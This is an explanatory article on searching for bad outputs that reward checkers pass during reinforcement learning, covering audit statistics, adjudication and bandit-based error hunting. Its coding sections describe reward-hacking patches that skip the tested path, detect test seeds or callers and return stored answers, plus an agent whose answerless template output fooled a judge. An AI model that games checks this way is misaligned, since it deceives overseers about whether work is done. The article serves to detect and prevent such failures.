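# Adversarial search for bad outputs that reward checkers miss

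## What a checker miss is and why random audits leave some unfound

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs and making similar outputs more probable. When a language model learns mathematics or programming this way, the reward often comes from a program, called a checker, rather than a person. For each task, the model being trained, called the policy, samples a group of outputs, and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used training algorithm, raises the probability of outputs whose reward is above their group's average. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, points out that this algorithm amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including outputs it accepts by mistake.

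The checker may be a rule that compares a final answer with a reference answer, a test suite that runs a program, or a second language model acting as judge. Each tests a substitute for what the designer wants, so an output can pass the check and still be bad.

In a coding task, the policy receives a bug report and must write a patch, which passes if the task's tests succeed afterwards. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined patches from SWE-smith, a public training set whose makers had kept each patch because it passed its tests. One patch left the fault in place and made the program skip the exact path that the test checks. Another checked for the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table included in the patch.

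In mathematics, the cause can be a single number in the checker's code. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited a checker with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, which allows a difference of one part in ten thousand. Such a checker rejects 51 when the right answer is 50, but accepts 10,001 when the right answer is 10,000. Xin tried 1,287 answers that were off by one. The checker accepted none of them when the reference answer was below 10,000 and all of them when it was 10,000 or more. The overall acceptance rate of 16.0% does not reveal that threshold.

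A miss is a bad output that the checker passes, where "bad" means wrong by the standard the designer intended. The checker can't identify its own misses, so a person or a stronger check has to judge each suspected one, and will often find that the output is not bad. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, collected 2,821 rewarded programs that a much larger set of tests rejected, but could verify only 47.57% of them as wrong.

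Papers on verifiable rewards call a miss a "false positive" because the checker has marked an incorrect output as correct. Ray (2026) uses the term "silent false positive" in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*. Someone who thinks of the checker as a detector of bad outputs would call the same event a "false negative", but "miss" means the same thing in both cases.

### The miss rate and the bad share among passes

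Two different percentages describe how often misses happen. Suppose a policy produces 10,000 outputs, of which 2,000 are bad, and the checker sorts them like this:

| | Checker passes | Checker fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Good outputs | 7,600 | 400 | 8,000 |
| Total | 7,700 | 2,300 | 10,000 |

The miss rate, P(pass | bad), is the share of bad outputs that pass, here 100 out of 2,000, or 5%. The bad share among passes, P(bad | pass), is the share of passing outputs that are bad, here 100 out of 7,700, or about 1.3%. Ray and Gupta and Joshi call the miss rate the false-positive rate.

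Bayes' rule connects the two. Write m for the miss rate, a for the share of good outputs that pass, and b for the share of all outputs that are bad. Then

P(bad | pass) = mb / (mb + a(1 − b)).

In the table, m is 5%, a is 95% and b is 20%. The bad share among passes changes with b, even if the checker, m and a stay the same. If the same policy gets much harder tasks, so that 80% of its outputs are bad, that share rises to about 17%. If the policy improves until only 2% of its outputs are bad, the share falls to about 0.1%.

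A checker's miss rate depends on which bad outputs it checks. If all the answers in the problem set had been below 10,000, the miss rate on Xin's off-by-one errors would have been zero.

For training, the bad share among passes is the more direct measure of harm, because it says what fraction of the rewarded outputs should not have earned the reward. Rajan estimated it on real training data. Of 873 passing SWE-smith patches whose text differed from the reference fix, 6.9% were wrong fixes; in a second set, R2E-Gym, the figure was 5.4% of 485, and in a third, Open-SWE-Traces, 2.3% of 384. Language models made all the final judgments of what counted as wrong, which is a reason to hold these figures loosely. (A second model's review of the SWE-smith cases would have put the first one nearer 10%.)

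Rajan also reports the share of tasks whose tests accept at least one patch that behaves differently from the reference. On 49 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, this share was 22.4% with one attacking model and 57.8% with a stronger one. It measures what an attacker can get past the tests, but gives neither the miss rate nor the share of passing outputs that are bad.

### What a clean random audit allows

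The usual way to estimate what share of passing outputs are bad is a random audit, in which someone draws passing outputs at random, with known probabilities, and inspects each one carefully. With the checker in the table, an auditor who inspected 300 passing outputs would find about four bad ones, but suppose the auditor finds none.

If a share p of the passing outputs is bad, the chance that n independent draws contain no bad one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report a series of operations without a complication, and stated it for n above 30.

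If a random audit of 300 passing outputs finds no bad ones, the upper bound on the rate of bad outputs is about 1%. In a log of a million passing outputs, that allows for up to 10,000 bad ones, though the true number may be far lower, or zero. Lowering the bound to one in ten thousand requires about 30,000 inspections that find no bad outputs. These figures assume that the inspector recognises every bad output. If the inspector overlooks half of them, the bound roughly doubles.

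A random audit is even less likely to find a particular kind of miss, meaning a group of misses that share one cause in the checker, such as the loose tolerance above. If one kind accounts for 100 of the million outputs in the log, an audit of 300 has about a 3% chance of including any of them, so it probably won't reveal the fault.

A fault that rare matters only if the policy can learn to use it. Gupta and Joshi call an error exploitable when the policy can produce what triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it. They describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker wrongly passed outputs containing the trigger "python", and the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. The damage was greater when the policy produced the trigger more often at the start and when the trigger added more reward. However, Zhang trained small models on a test suite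 with natural gaps and saw no growth in the share of rewarded misses over 400 training steps. A rare kind of miss may therefore stay rare. An audit of the present log cannot determine whether it will, and will probably not reveal that kind of miss at all.

### Twenty thousand pages for one error

People who built classifiers faced the same difficulty long before anyone trained language models against checkers. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost describe a firm that screens web pages for hate speech so that advertisements do not appear beside it. Fewer than 0.1% of pages contain any. The severe error is to pass a hateful page as benign. They suppose a "relatively accurate" classifier with a "95% error rate" on each class, which must be a slip for 95% accuracy. At 95% accuracy, the severe error occurs with probability 0.001 × 0.05, or once in 20,000 pages, which matches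 their figure, whereas a 95% error rate would produce one in about every 1,050. Among those 20,000 pages, inspectors would also see about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had flagged.

Inspecting only the pages that pass avoids the false alarms but hardly shortens the search, because about 19,000 of the 20,000 pages pass and only one of those is bad. This classifier has a 5% miss rate, the same as the checker in the table, but its share of bad pages among passes is about 250 times smaller than the checker's because bad pages are so much rarer. Distinct forms of hate speech are even rarer, such as hatred of dwarves and of data miners, both real cases that Attenberg and colleagues mention.

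A firm that filters billions of pages will let many such errors through, and its auditors will see almost none of them. Attenberg and colleagues propose paying members of the public to look for these errors, much as companies hire friendly hackers to break into their own systems. This is adversarial search, in which people or programs deliberately look for misses where someone expects them to be. It has a better chance of finding misses than a random audit, but it is less useful for estimating how common they are, because the probability of drawing each output is no longer known.

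### Confident errors

Many classifiers give a confidence score with each verdict, so auditors can inspect the outputs with the lowest scores instead of sampling at random. Much of the research on active learning, the selective choice of examples for people to label, uses some form of this method. It works well for finding errors in bulk, but it tends to miss outputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

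Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, separate a model's errors by the model's confidence in them. They call low-confidence errors "known unknowns", because the low score is already a sign of possible error, and high-confidence errors "unknown unknowns". Their example is a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two groups in that training set, so the classifier may learn only colour and then label a white dog a cat with high confidence.

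Sampling near the decision boundary, the score at which the verdict flips, misses confident errors such as the white dog. In an invented example, a judge model passes 10,000 outputs. Its score is near the boundary on 500 of them, of which 100 (20%) are bad. Its score is close to certain on the other 9,500, of which 95 (1%) are bad. An auditor who inspects 300 outputs near the boundary will find about 60 bad ones, but none of the 95 confident errors. A random sample of 300 from all 10,000 would contain only about six bad outputs, but about three of them would be confident errors.

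Attenberg and colleagues describe spreading inspections evenly over bands of confidence as standard practice for such classifiers. This finds more errors than uniform sampling, but most of them lie near the decision boundary. With ten bands, and all 9,500 near-certain passes in the top one, only 30 of the 300 inspections would go to that band. Together, those 30 would have about a one in four chance of catching any confident error.

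Searching for confident errors is feasible only because they tend to cluster. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that errors caused by bias in the training data are grouped in certain regions, as all the white dogs are, so finding one helps find others. The assumption suits checkers well, since a loose tolerance or an untested input lets through many similar bad outputs.

### What confidence means for a checker

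For a checker that returns only pass or fail, it is unclear what "confident" should mean. When the checker is a judge model, the probability it assigns to the word of its verdict is a poor guide, though it is the natural candidate. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that these probabilities cluster above 0.999 when the judge writes its verdict in a structured format, which leaves almost no differences to rank by. On three Qwen3.5 models, a correct verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one in only 32% to 49% of comparisons, below the 50% expected by chance.

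Judges' stated probabilities are more accurate than their word probabilities. In tests on 490 pairs of answers, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found an average gap between probability and observed frequency of 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for word probabilities. Those judges chose the better of two answers, so the figures may not apply exactly to pass/fail verdicts. Tian, Han and colleagues also found, in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), that stated confidence significantly overstates how often judges are right. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) observes that until someone corrects for this, a user cannot tell a well-founded verdict from a guess.

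Another check is to run the judge several times and count how often it agrees with itself. This measures consistency, but a judge with a blind spot will be consistently wrong. In two of Rajan's runs, a judge voted over three samples on whether a new test would stop a known wrong patch. Of the cases where the vote was yes, 31 could be checked by execution, and in 14 of those the test did not stop the patch. Using different judges helps less than their number suggests because they make the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Kohli in which nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

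A test suite only passes or fails a program, which leaves nothing to measure, and a second run normally gives the same verdict. Zhang stresses that a suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time the program appears, so the error never averages out. Reading the code doesn't usually reveal the problem either, since the wrong programs in Zhang's data look like honest attempts. A numeric checker does have a margin, the distance between an answer and the edge of the tolerance, but that margin can mislead just as a confident classifier can. With Xin's tolerance and a reference answer of 1,000,000, the wrong answer 1,000,001 is a hundred times closer to the reference than the rule requires.

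Every pass from a test suite looks equally certain, and an auditor has no score for picking out the doubtful ones. But the auditor can study which inputs the tests cover and what a wrong program could do on the rest.

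## Setting up the search: where candidates come from and who confirms them

An adversarial search needs candidates, meaning outputs that pass the checker but may be bad, and an adjudicator, the person or stronger check that decides whether each candidate is bad. Candidates can come from the policy's logs, fresh samples, edits to the policy's outputs, or an attacker who writes wrong outputs from scratch. These sources differ in how much effort they take and in how closely they match what the policy produces, which matters because training can reinforce only what the policy produces.

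### Logged outputs and fresh samples

Logged outputs cost nothing to generate, and each rewarded one proves that the policy could produce it, but checking them again costs money. Rajan examined SWE-smith patches from such a log, though it held fine-tuning data rather than a record of reinforcement learning. Extra checks on 873 patches cost $45.88 in model fees, or about five cents each. Logs can also be awkward to use. The R2E-Gym logs did not contain the patches, so Rajan had to rebuild each one by replaying the recorded edits.

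A log can contain misses that nobody would have thought to look for. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) trained an agent against a checker that used a language model to compare the agent's messages with a reference. On search tasks, where the agent only had to report an answer, it learned to send long strings of template code that contained no answer, and the checker passed them. But a log records only what the agent has done so far, so a log from early in training would not have contained this trick.

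Fresh samples require one round of generation, and they match the current policy if the auditor draws them with the same settings as in training. The auditor can also draw more of them on tasks that look weak. Before training starts, the auditor can sample from the untrained model instead. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from an untrained model on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, then ran the programs that passed on MBPP+, which adds about 105 tests per task. On tasks where this exposed at least one suspected miss, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in later training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

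The untrained models also made much the same mistakes. Zhang looked at 11 recurring faults among programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. For 9 of them, the untrained models produced the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained ones. The models were small and the training run was short, and longer training could move a model further from its starting point.

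Sixteen samples can also be too few. On a hard task, only four may pass. If none of those four looks bad, up to 60% of passing programs could still be suspect. Suspected misses later turned up in the training logs on 74 tasks that had looked clean in the first samples.

### Edited outputs and outputs written from scratch

An editor, either a person or a program, can take a correct output of the policy and break it, for instance by changing "less than" to "at most" in a loop. Edits take little effort, and the rest of the output keeps the policy's style. If the editor knows that the change makes the output wrong, little further checking is needed. However, the mistakes the editor chooses may differ from the ones the policy makes.

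Froger and colleagues also tested their checker with edits, but they edited the reference solutions, so their candidates were further from the policy's own outputs. They changed sequences of actions in ways known to preserve or destroy correctness, then compared the checker's verdicts with the expected ones. They warn that such tests catch only behaviour that someone anticipated, and that the edited sequences may not resemble a real agent's. They therefore also labelled 450 sequences from real agents by hand. About 1% of the sequences their checker passed were failures, compared with 47% for a simpler checker, a language model that judged everything in one prompt.

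The remaining source of candidates is an attacker who sees the task and its tests and writes a wrong output meant to pass them. Rajan gave a language model the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct patch, labelled as the fix to avoid. The model wrote 127 patches for $1.43, and 25 of them passed. One patch checked which function had called it and behaved differently inside the two tests. Candidates from this source are the furthest from what the policy writes, and it may never produce anything like them.

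An attacker can also fail by writing a correct patch. When Rajan withheld the excerpt of the correct patch from a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, 28 of its 91 passing patches were the correct fix, compared with 6 of 141 when the prompt included the excerpt. When the correct fix is small, it may be the shortest patch that passes. An auditor who counted every passing patch as a miss would have blamed the tests for accepting correct work.

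### A real miss, a faulty check or an open question

Sometimes the candidate is truly bad. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) examined programs that language models wrote for HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Manual checks found 19 programs that passed every test but were not fully correct. One of them, by GPT-3.5, fails when x is 0, a value that none of the problem's tests use.

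Sometimes the stronger check is wrong. In one MBPP task, a program must find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution overwrites its stored maximum instead of keeping the larger value, so for "Aaa" it returns 0 when the right answer is 1. MBPP+ takes its expected answers from that solution, and Zhang found that 48 of its 102 tests for this task have wrong expected answers. A correct program therefore passes the original tests but fails the extra ones, so it looks like a bad output that the original tests missed. In another task the input must be an integer, but three of the extra tests use floating-point numbers such as 1000000.0, which crash programs written for integers.

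In other cases the task description does not establish whether a candidate is wrong. A third MBPP task asks whether an expression is balanced without saying whether an empty one counts. MBPP+ tests the empty string, and 60 of the 81 candidates on this task failed only that test. Zhang classed those 60 as ambiguous and the other 21, which failed for other reasons, as wrong.

Mathematics has similar cases. Ray ran an open-source answer checker, math-verify, on generated responses. It accepted all ten responses that gave the right number in running text without a marked final answer. Ray's own reference checker, which requires the marker, rejected them. Whether those responses are bad depends on whether the task asked for a marked answer.

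A real miss requires changing the checker, a faulty reference requires correcting the reference, and an open question requires rewriting the task. If the auditor treats all three as misses, the new checker will reject good outputs.

### Why a stricter check is only a stand-in

A stricter check can't reliably settle the matter automatically, because it is also a substitute for what the designer wants and has its own errors. Ray calls the strict checkers in those experiments "an operational proxy" for correctness and notes that their record of no misses covers only the generated cases.

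A larger test suite may not include all the tests in the smaller one. On 313 of 378 MBPP tasks, the original and extra tests share no inputs. When Zhang trained models on the extra tests alone, 1.4% of the rewarded programs failed the original tests.

Errors in reference material are also well documented:

- *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) reproduces an incorrect reference solution from HumanEval, and reports that 9.8% of the code benchmarks it surveyed have no reference code at all.
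- *MHPP* (2024) traces 18.82% of the model errors it examined on MBPP to the benchmark itself. Unclear descriptions accounted for 10.59%, and missing constraints or incorrect tests for 8.23%.
- An OpenAI audit that Rajan cites looked at 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.

Even a working reference fix can depart from the task. In 15 of the SWE-smith cases that Rajan reviewed, the suspected patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference fix did.

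### Twenty false reports out of thirty

A small error rate in the adjudicator can make most reported misses false, because bad outputs are rare among passing ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 passing outputs are bad. The adjudicator flags all 10, but it also flags 2% of the 990 good ones, or about 20. About 20 of the 30 or so reported misses are then false.

In general, let p be the share of candidates that are bad, s the share of bad candidates that the adjudicator condemns, and f the share of good candidates that the adjudicator wrongly condemns. Then

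share of reported misses that are false = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + sp).

Suppose 1% of candidates are bad and the adjudicator catches all of them. For even half of its reports to be true, it can wrongly condemn at most about 1% of good outputs. For nine in ten to be true, it can wrongly condemn only about one good output in 900.

Raising p, the share of candidates that are bad, helps as much as lowering f, the rate at which the adjudicator rejects good ones. Rajan first ran the 873 SWE-smith patches alongside the reference fixes and found 169 that gave a different answer on a case described in the bug report. Only those 169 went to review, and the first reviewer judged 60 of them wrong. If that verdict is right, an adjudicator with a 2% error rate would wrongly reject about 16 good patches when reviewing all 873, but only about two when reviewing the 169. However, any bad patch that behaved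 correctly in the trial runs never reaches the adjudicator.

### Making the verdicts more reliable

When the output is a program, the best check is to run it. Rajan's procedure first compares the text of each patch with the reference fix and removes the patches that match. A language model then writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks which of them the bug report describes. The script runs twice on the reference fix, to identify and drop inputs with unstable results, and then once on each remaining candidate. The text comparison ruled out three of the 14 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the first attacker seemed to have broken, because only the correct fix had passed their tests. Without it, the measured share of tasks that accept a wrong patch would have been 28.6% instead of 22.4%. The scripts showed that 18 of the 20 remaining patches behaved differently from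 the reference, including at least one on each of the other 11 tasks.

Execution establishes that two programs differ, but not that the difference matters. Of the 169 patches that went to review, the first reviewer judged 91 harmless, since they differed only in things like ordering or formatting, and 18 unclear. For 55 of the 60 judged wrong, Rajan also obtained a test that the reference passes and the patch fails, which anyone can rerun. (Running it on the reference is essential, because most of the repair tests that a language model wrote in the same project failed there.)

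Judgments that running the code can't settle need written rules. Zhang began with a blind hand check of 24 candidates and had to void it because 8 verdicts depended on faults in the tests rather than in the programs. A second check, of 20 programs already labelled as wrong, overturned 6 of the labels. Zhang then wrote rules for individual tasks, signed each one and applied them to every candidate. Exemptions added along the way cut the share judged truly wrong from about 69% to about half, although the programs had not changed.

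A second, independent labeller catches many mistakes. In the example above, suppose two labellers each mark 2% of the good outputs as bad, their errors are independent, and a third labeller decides wherever they disagree. The third would review about 39 good outputs, and the expected number of false reports would fall from 20 to about one. But real labellers, like judge models, share some of their errors. For example, two people who trust the same faulty reference solution will both mark a correct program as bad.

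Rajan's two reviewers were different language models, and the second did not see the first one's verdicts. They agreed on 79% of the 169 patches. Cohen's kappa was 0.58, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The second reviewer confirmed 56 of the 60 patches the first had judged wrong and flagged 32 more. Rajan leaves the disagreements unresolved and reports a range. Of the 873 patches, 6.4% are wrong if both reviewers must agree, and 10.5% if either is enough.

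Labellers should also not know where an output came from. Someone who knows that an attacker wrote a program to be wrong has a reason to condemn it before reading it. Zhang tested a related effect by telling judge models that a program was their own or another model's. The claim shifted DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgments in a way that depended on the program's real author, but had no detectable effect on MiMo-v2.5-Pro's. Mixing known good outputs in with the candidates also helps, because the share of these good outputs that a labeller condemns is an estimate of f.

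### Eight evaluators on identical outputs

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of adjudicator can change a result in red teaming, where researchers try to make a model produce harmful output. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator judges harmful. The evaluator does the adjudicator's job, but judges harm rather than correctness. Of the 76 papers they reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

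They applied eight evaluators from those papers to the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama-2 and half from Llama-3. One evaluator was a list of refusal phrases, three were classifiers, and four were prompts for GPT-4o. On the Llama-3 responses, the success rate was 1.9% with the HarmBench classifier, 7.7% with OpenAI's moderation tool, and 5.0% with a human annotator's labels.

The choice also changed which model looked safer. With the HarmBench classifier, Llama-2 was more vulnerable than Llama-3 (4.4% against 1.9%), although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. With OpenAI's tool, Llama-3 was significantly more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%). The human labels showed little difference between the two models. Some of the disagreement came from different standards, such as whether an obviously absurd fake news story counts as harmful, and some came from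 errors, such as OpenAI's tool flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs.

Even with the same judge, the choice of cutoff could change the measured success rate. When GPT-4o was prompted to score harm from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 and above counted as successes, but 1.3% if only 5s counted. For another judge, which used a 0–10 scale, the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cutoff tried, because its scores clustered at the two ends of the scale.

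The same data show the base-rate problem. The annotator labelled 48 of the 1,040 responses as harmful. Llama Guard 3, another of the classifiers, caught 45 of those but also flagged 20 of the other 992, which is the same 2% error rate as the invented adjudicator above. So 20 of its 65 flags, or 31%, were false. The adjudicator's share was two in three, and Llama Guard 3's was lower only because harmful responses were nearly five times as common as bad outputs in that example. For OpenAI's tool, 45 of 58 flags were false.

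All these error counts come from the labels of one annotator, who wrote the criterion after a pilot round, fixed it before labelling and did not see the evaluators' verdicts. Wan and colleagues treat the labels as a reference point rather than the truth, since another annotator might have labelled some cases differently. They recommend that researchers state their criterion, report the judge's prompt, version and cutoff, and check whether a comparison still holds under a second evaluator.

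## Searching for confident errors with human help

An auditor can let strangers search for errors if an adjudicator checks every claim. In 2011, Attenberg and colleagues used a system called Beat the Machine to test their proposal to pay the public for finding errors. The design took several attempts, and anyone who offers a bounty for checker misses will probably face most of the same problems.

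### Slow feedback, easy errors and cheating

In the first version, workers from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk submitted web addresses that they expected a classifier to get wrong. They earned one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each confirmed error. Trusted judges labelled the pages, and a worker won if the judges' label differed from the classifier's. The judges took between a few minutes and a few hours, so workers could not tell whether they were playing well.

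Attenberg and colleagues then showed hunters the classifier's label immediately. A hunter who thought the label was wrong could submit the page for provisional points, which were converted to money once a judge agreed.

This led to two other problems. The researchers most wanted hateful pages that the classifier passed as benign, but hunters found it much easier to collect harmless pages that it flagged as hateful. Some hunters also cheated by submitting random addresses and insisting every time that the classifier was wrong.

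The first fix was to split the task by type of error. In one task, hunters looked only for offensive pages that the classifier passed, and in the other, only for benign pages that it flagged. Hunters found this easier to understand, and it saved the judges work. In the first task, a page that the classifier clearly labels hateful cannot be one it missed, so software can reject it without sending it to a judge.

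The second fix was to pay hunters in proportion to the classifier's confidence in its wrong verdict. They earned the full 50 cents for a page it got wrong with nearly 100% confidence, and less for one it got wrong with 75% confidence. They also received a small bonus for pages that the classifier got right with low confidence, such as a hateful page that it rated only 60% likely to be hateful.

### What the hunters found

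Attenberg and colleagues tested the final design on two classifiers and compared it with random sampling spread evenly across confidence bands. For adult content, more than 25% of the hunters' submissions were errors, compared with 16% of the sampled pages. For hate speech, the figures were 27% and 9%.

A quarter of the hunters' errors were severe, meaning the classifier was 100% confident that an offensive page was benign. About one submission in 15 exposed a severe error, while the random sample turned up mostly borderline cases. The hunters were also cheap. Base pay and error bonuses for 100 hate-speech submissions would come to at most $13.70, or about 51 cents per error, before the judges' wages.

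The comparison somewhat favors the hunters because they saw the classifier's verdict before submitting and could discard pages it got right, whereas every page in the random sample counted. The percentages show how much of the judges' time was spent on real errors, but not how many pages the hunters looked at to find them.

Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the errors were isolated. They trained a new model to separate offensive from benign pages using only the hunters' finds, then tested it on finds held out from training. It did well, which suggests that the errors followed regular patterns. A model trained similarly on the randomly sampled pages did less well, and each model did poorly on the other's pages. The two methods seem to find different errors, so neither can replace the other. But some of the regularity may come from the hunters, since anyone who was paid for one page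 had an incentive to submit similar ones.

### Offering a bounty on a checker

When the checker is a program, hunters can run it themselves and see immediately whether an output passes. They still need an adjudicator to confirm that the output is bad.

Splitting the task also matters for checkers. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had language models write checkers for agent tasks and found that the finished checkers erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions. A bounty on any error would probably attract mostly these wrong rejections, which are real faults but different from accepting bad outputs. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for such generated checkers, tests for the two kinds of error separately. Some of its test cases are correct solutions in an unusual form, which a checker should pass, and others are ordinary errors or deliberate attacks, which it should fail. Each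 case is labeled before any checker runs.

In a bounty for misses, software can discard every output that the checker rejects, but the adjudicator still has to spend time on correct outputs that hunters dishonestly report as bad.

Paying by confidence is harder to carry over to a test suite, which gives every passing program the same verdict, so every miss would earn the top bonus. That is fair in the sense that every miss earns the policy the full reward, but a flat bonus gives hunters no reason to look for a second fault once they have found an easy one. An organiser could pay well for the first example of a fault and little for repeats, or pay more for outputs that the policy is likely to produce. Either scheme requires the organiser to work out a number to base the bonus on, which the classifier supplied automatically.

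When a checker gives a graded score, a program can search for confident errors in a way closer to the original scheme, because the score can guide the search where a pass or fail can't. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), a language model trained on reversed preferences writes bad answers while a reward model's score steers its choice of words towards high reward, and a second term keeps the text fluent.

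### Spending labels on a fixed pool

Lakkaraju and colleagues had people label items that an algorithm picks from an existing pool, which is simpler than hunting for errors. The pool contains every item that the classifier put in a "critical class" with confidence above a threshold (65% in the experiments). The critical class is one where mistakes are serious, which for a reward checker is "pass". Each confident error scores 1, minus a small deduction for the label, and the aim is to get the highest total score within a fixed number of labels.

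The algorithm first divides the pool into groups. A pattern-mining program lists candidate descriptions, such as "contains this word but not that one", and the algorithm picks from them one at a time until they cover the whole pool. It favors descriptions that are short, cover many items not yet covered, and group items that are more similar to each other, in features and confidence, than to the rest.

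A bandit algorithm then decides where each label goes. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits": a gambler with several machines must balance trying new ones against returning to those that have paid. Here each group is a machine. The algorithm takes one item from every group, and after that always draws from the group with the highest value of

average score so far + √(2 ln N / n),

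where n is the number of labels spent on that group and N is the total over all groups. The second term is large for groups with few labels, so the algorithm returns to them from time to time.

Labeling an item removes it from its group, so old results slowly go out of date. The algorithm therefore weights each result by the number of items left in the group now, divided by the number left just after that result. The average uses these weights, and n and N are sums of them.

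### An example with three groups

Suppose a log holds 100 answers to arithmetic problems that passed a checker with the loose tolerance Xin audited. Group A has 10 answers to problems whose reference answer is 10,000 or more, group B has 40 fractions, and group C has 50 smaller whole numbers. An answer that is off by one can pass only in group A. The first three labels, one per group, reveal a miss in A and good answers in B and C. Leaving out the charge for labels, which would lower every value equally, the search continues like this:

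| Labels spent | Latest result | A | B | C | Next label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | miss in A only | 2.48 | 1.48 | 1.48 | A |
| 4 | A: bad | 2.20 | 1.65 | 1.65 | A |
| 5 | A: good | 1.70 | 1.75 | 1.75 | B (tied with C) |
| 6 | B: good | 1.76 | 1.32 | 1.86 | C |
| 7 | C: good | 1.82 | 1.38 | 1.38 | A |

After five labels, group A has produced two misses and then one good answer, leaving 9, 8 and 7 items in turn. The weights are 7/9, 7/8 and 1, which sum to 2.65, so the weighted average is 1.65/2.65, or 0.62. The second term adds 1.08, bringing the total to 1.70, just below the 1.75 of the two neglected groups, so the algorithm tries those before returning to A. Three of the first seven labels therefore go to group A, whereas a random sample of seven would include less than one answer from it on average.

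### How well the groups work, and what they need

Lakkaraju and colleagues used entropy to measure how concentrated the errors were in their groups. Entropy is low when a few groups hold most of the errors, and it was 32–37% lower for their groups than for random groups of the same sizes. The bandit came closest to an ideal choice of groups on three of their four datasets, and a standard alternative did slightly better on the fourth. In an experiment modelled on their black-dog example, the bandit often sampled from the groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, where the classifier was frequently wrong, but seldom from the white cats. It kept sampling the chihuahuas until all of them had been labelled.

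If a checker gives no confidence scores, a search can group items only by their features. Lakkaraju and colleagues found that a standard clustering method gave much higher entropy with features alone than with features and confidence together. They allow a proxy for confidence, but a test suite has no obvious one.

The method also assumes that the errors can be distinguished using the available features. In the example they can, because the size of the reference answer determines whether the tolerance is too loose. For programs, the words in the code may be less useful features than whether the program refers to the test inputs or takes a different path when a test runs it.

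Scale is another difficulty. The experiments labeled 20% of each pool, which would mean 200,000 labels for a log of a million passing outputs. Rajan paid about five cents per patch for machine checks. At that rate, the labels would cost about $10,500, and human labeling would cost far more.

Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, object that a search that favours a few groups will miss errors scattered thinly over many. They instead examine every confident prediction, looking for images that the classifier represents differently from how people describe them. One of their classifiers, trained on zebras, birds and trains, labelled an aeroplane as a bird with a confidence of 0.999. For each image, the method ranks the others by similarity, once using the classifier's features and once using the nouns in people's captions.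 It treats the images where the two rankings agree least as the most likely errors. A test suite has no learned features, so the first ranking can't be computed for it.

### Rewarding coverage instead of counting errors

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, argue that scoring a search by how many errors it finds rewards the wrong kind of search. In one of their image experiments, most of the first five errors that an optimal bandit found were tabby cats near a cage. Under this scoring, another such tabby counts as much as the first example of a new fault. Counting also ignores whether the errors show how far a faulty region extends, and whether that region contains many inputs or very few.

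Their alternative gives credit for how much of the pool the known errors explain:

U = Σₓ c(x) · max sim(x, q).

The sum runs over every item x in the pool, c(x) is the classifier's confidence in its prediction for x, and the maximum is over all errors q found so far. The similarity sim(x, q) is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as items get further apart. A new error close to an old one adds little to the sum, because the old one is already similar to the same items.

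In the example above, suppose that answers are fully similar within a group and not at all similar across groups, and that every c(x) is 1. The known misses already cover all 10 answers in group A, so another would add nothing, whereas a first miss would add 40 in B and 50 in C. The algorithm multiplies each gain by the estimated chance that the next label reveals a miss, which is

(λφ₀ + misses found in the group) / (λ + labels spent on the group),

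where φ₀ is the starting estimate and λ sets how slowly it changes. With φ₀ = 0.1 and λ = 2, the chance after seven labels is 44% in A and 5% in the other two groups. The expected gains are 0 in A, 2 in B and 2.5 in C. The next label therefore goes to C, whereas the bandit would return to A.

In Bansal and Weld's tests on four datasets, this search scored 24% to 46% higher on coverage than the bandit of Lakkaraju and colleagues. On average, it reached 60.9% of the coverage of a similar search that was given the location of every error in advance. The bandit scored lower than even a search that labelled the least confident items first, but it was not designed to maximise coverage, so these results do not show that the new method finds more errors.

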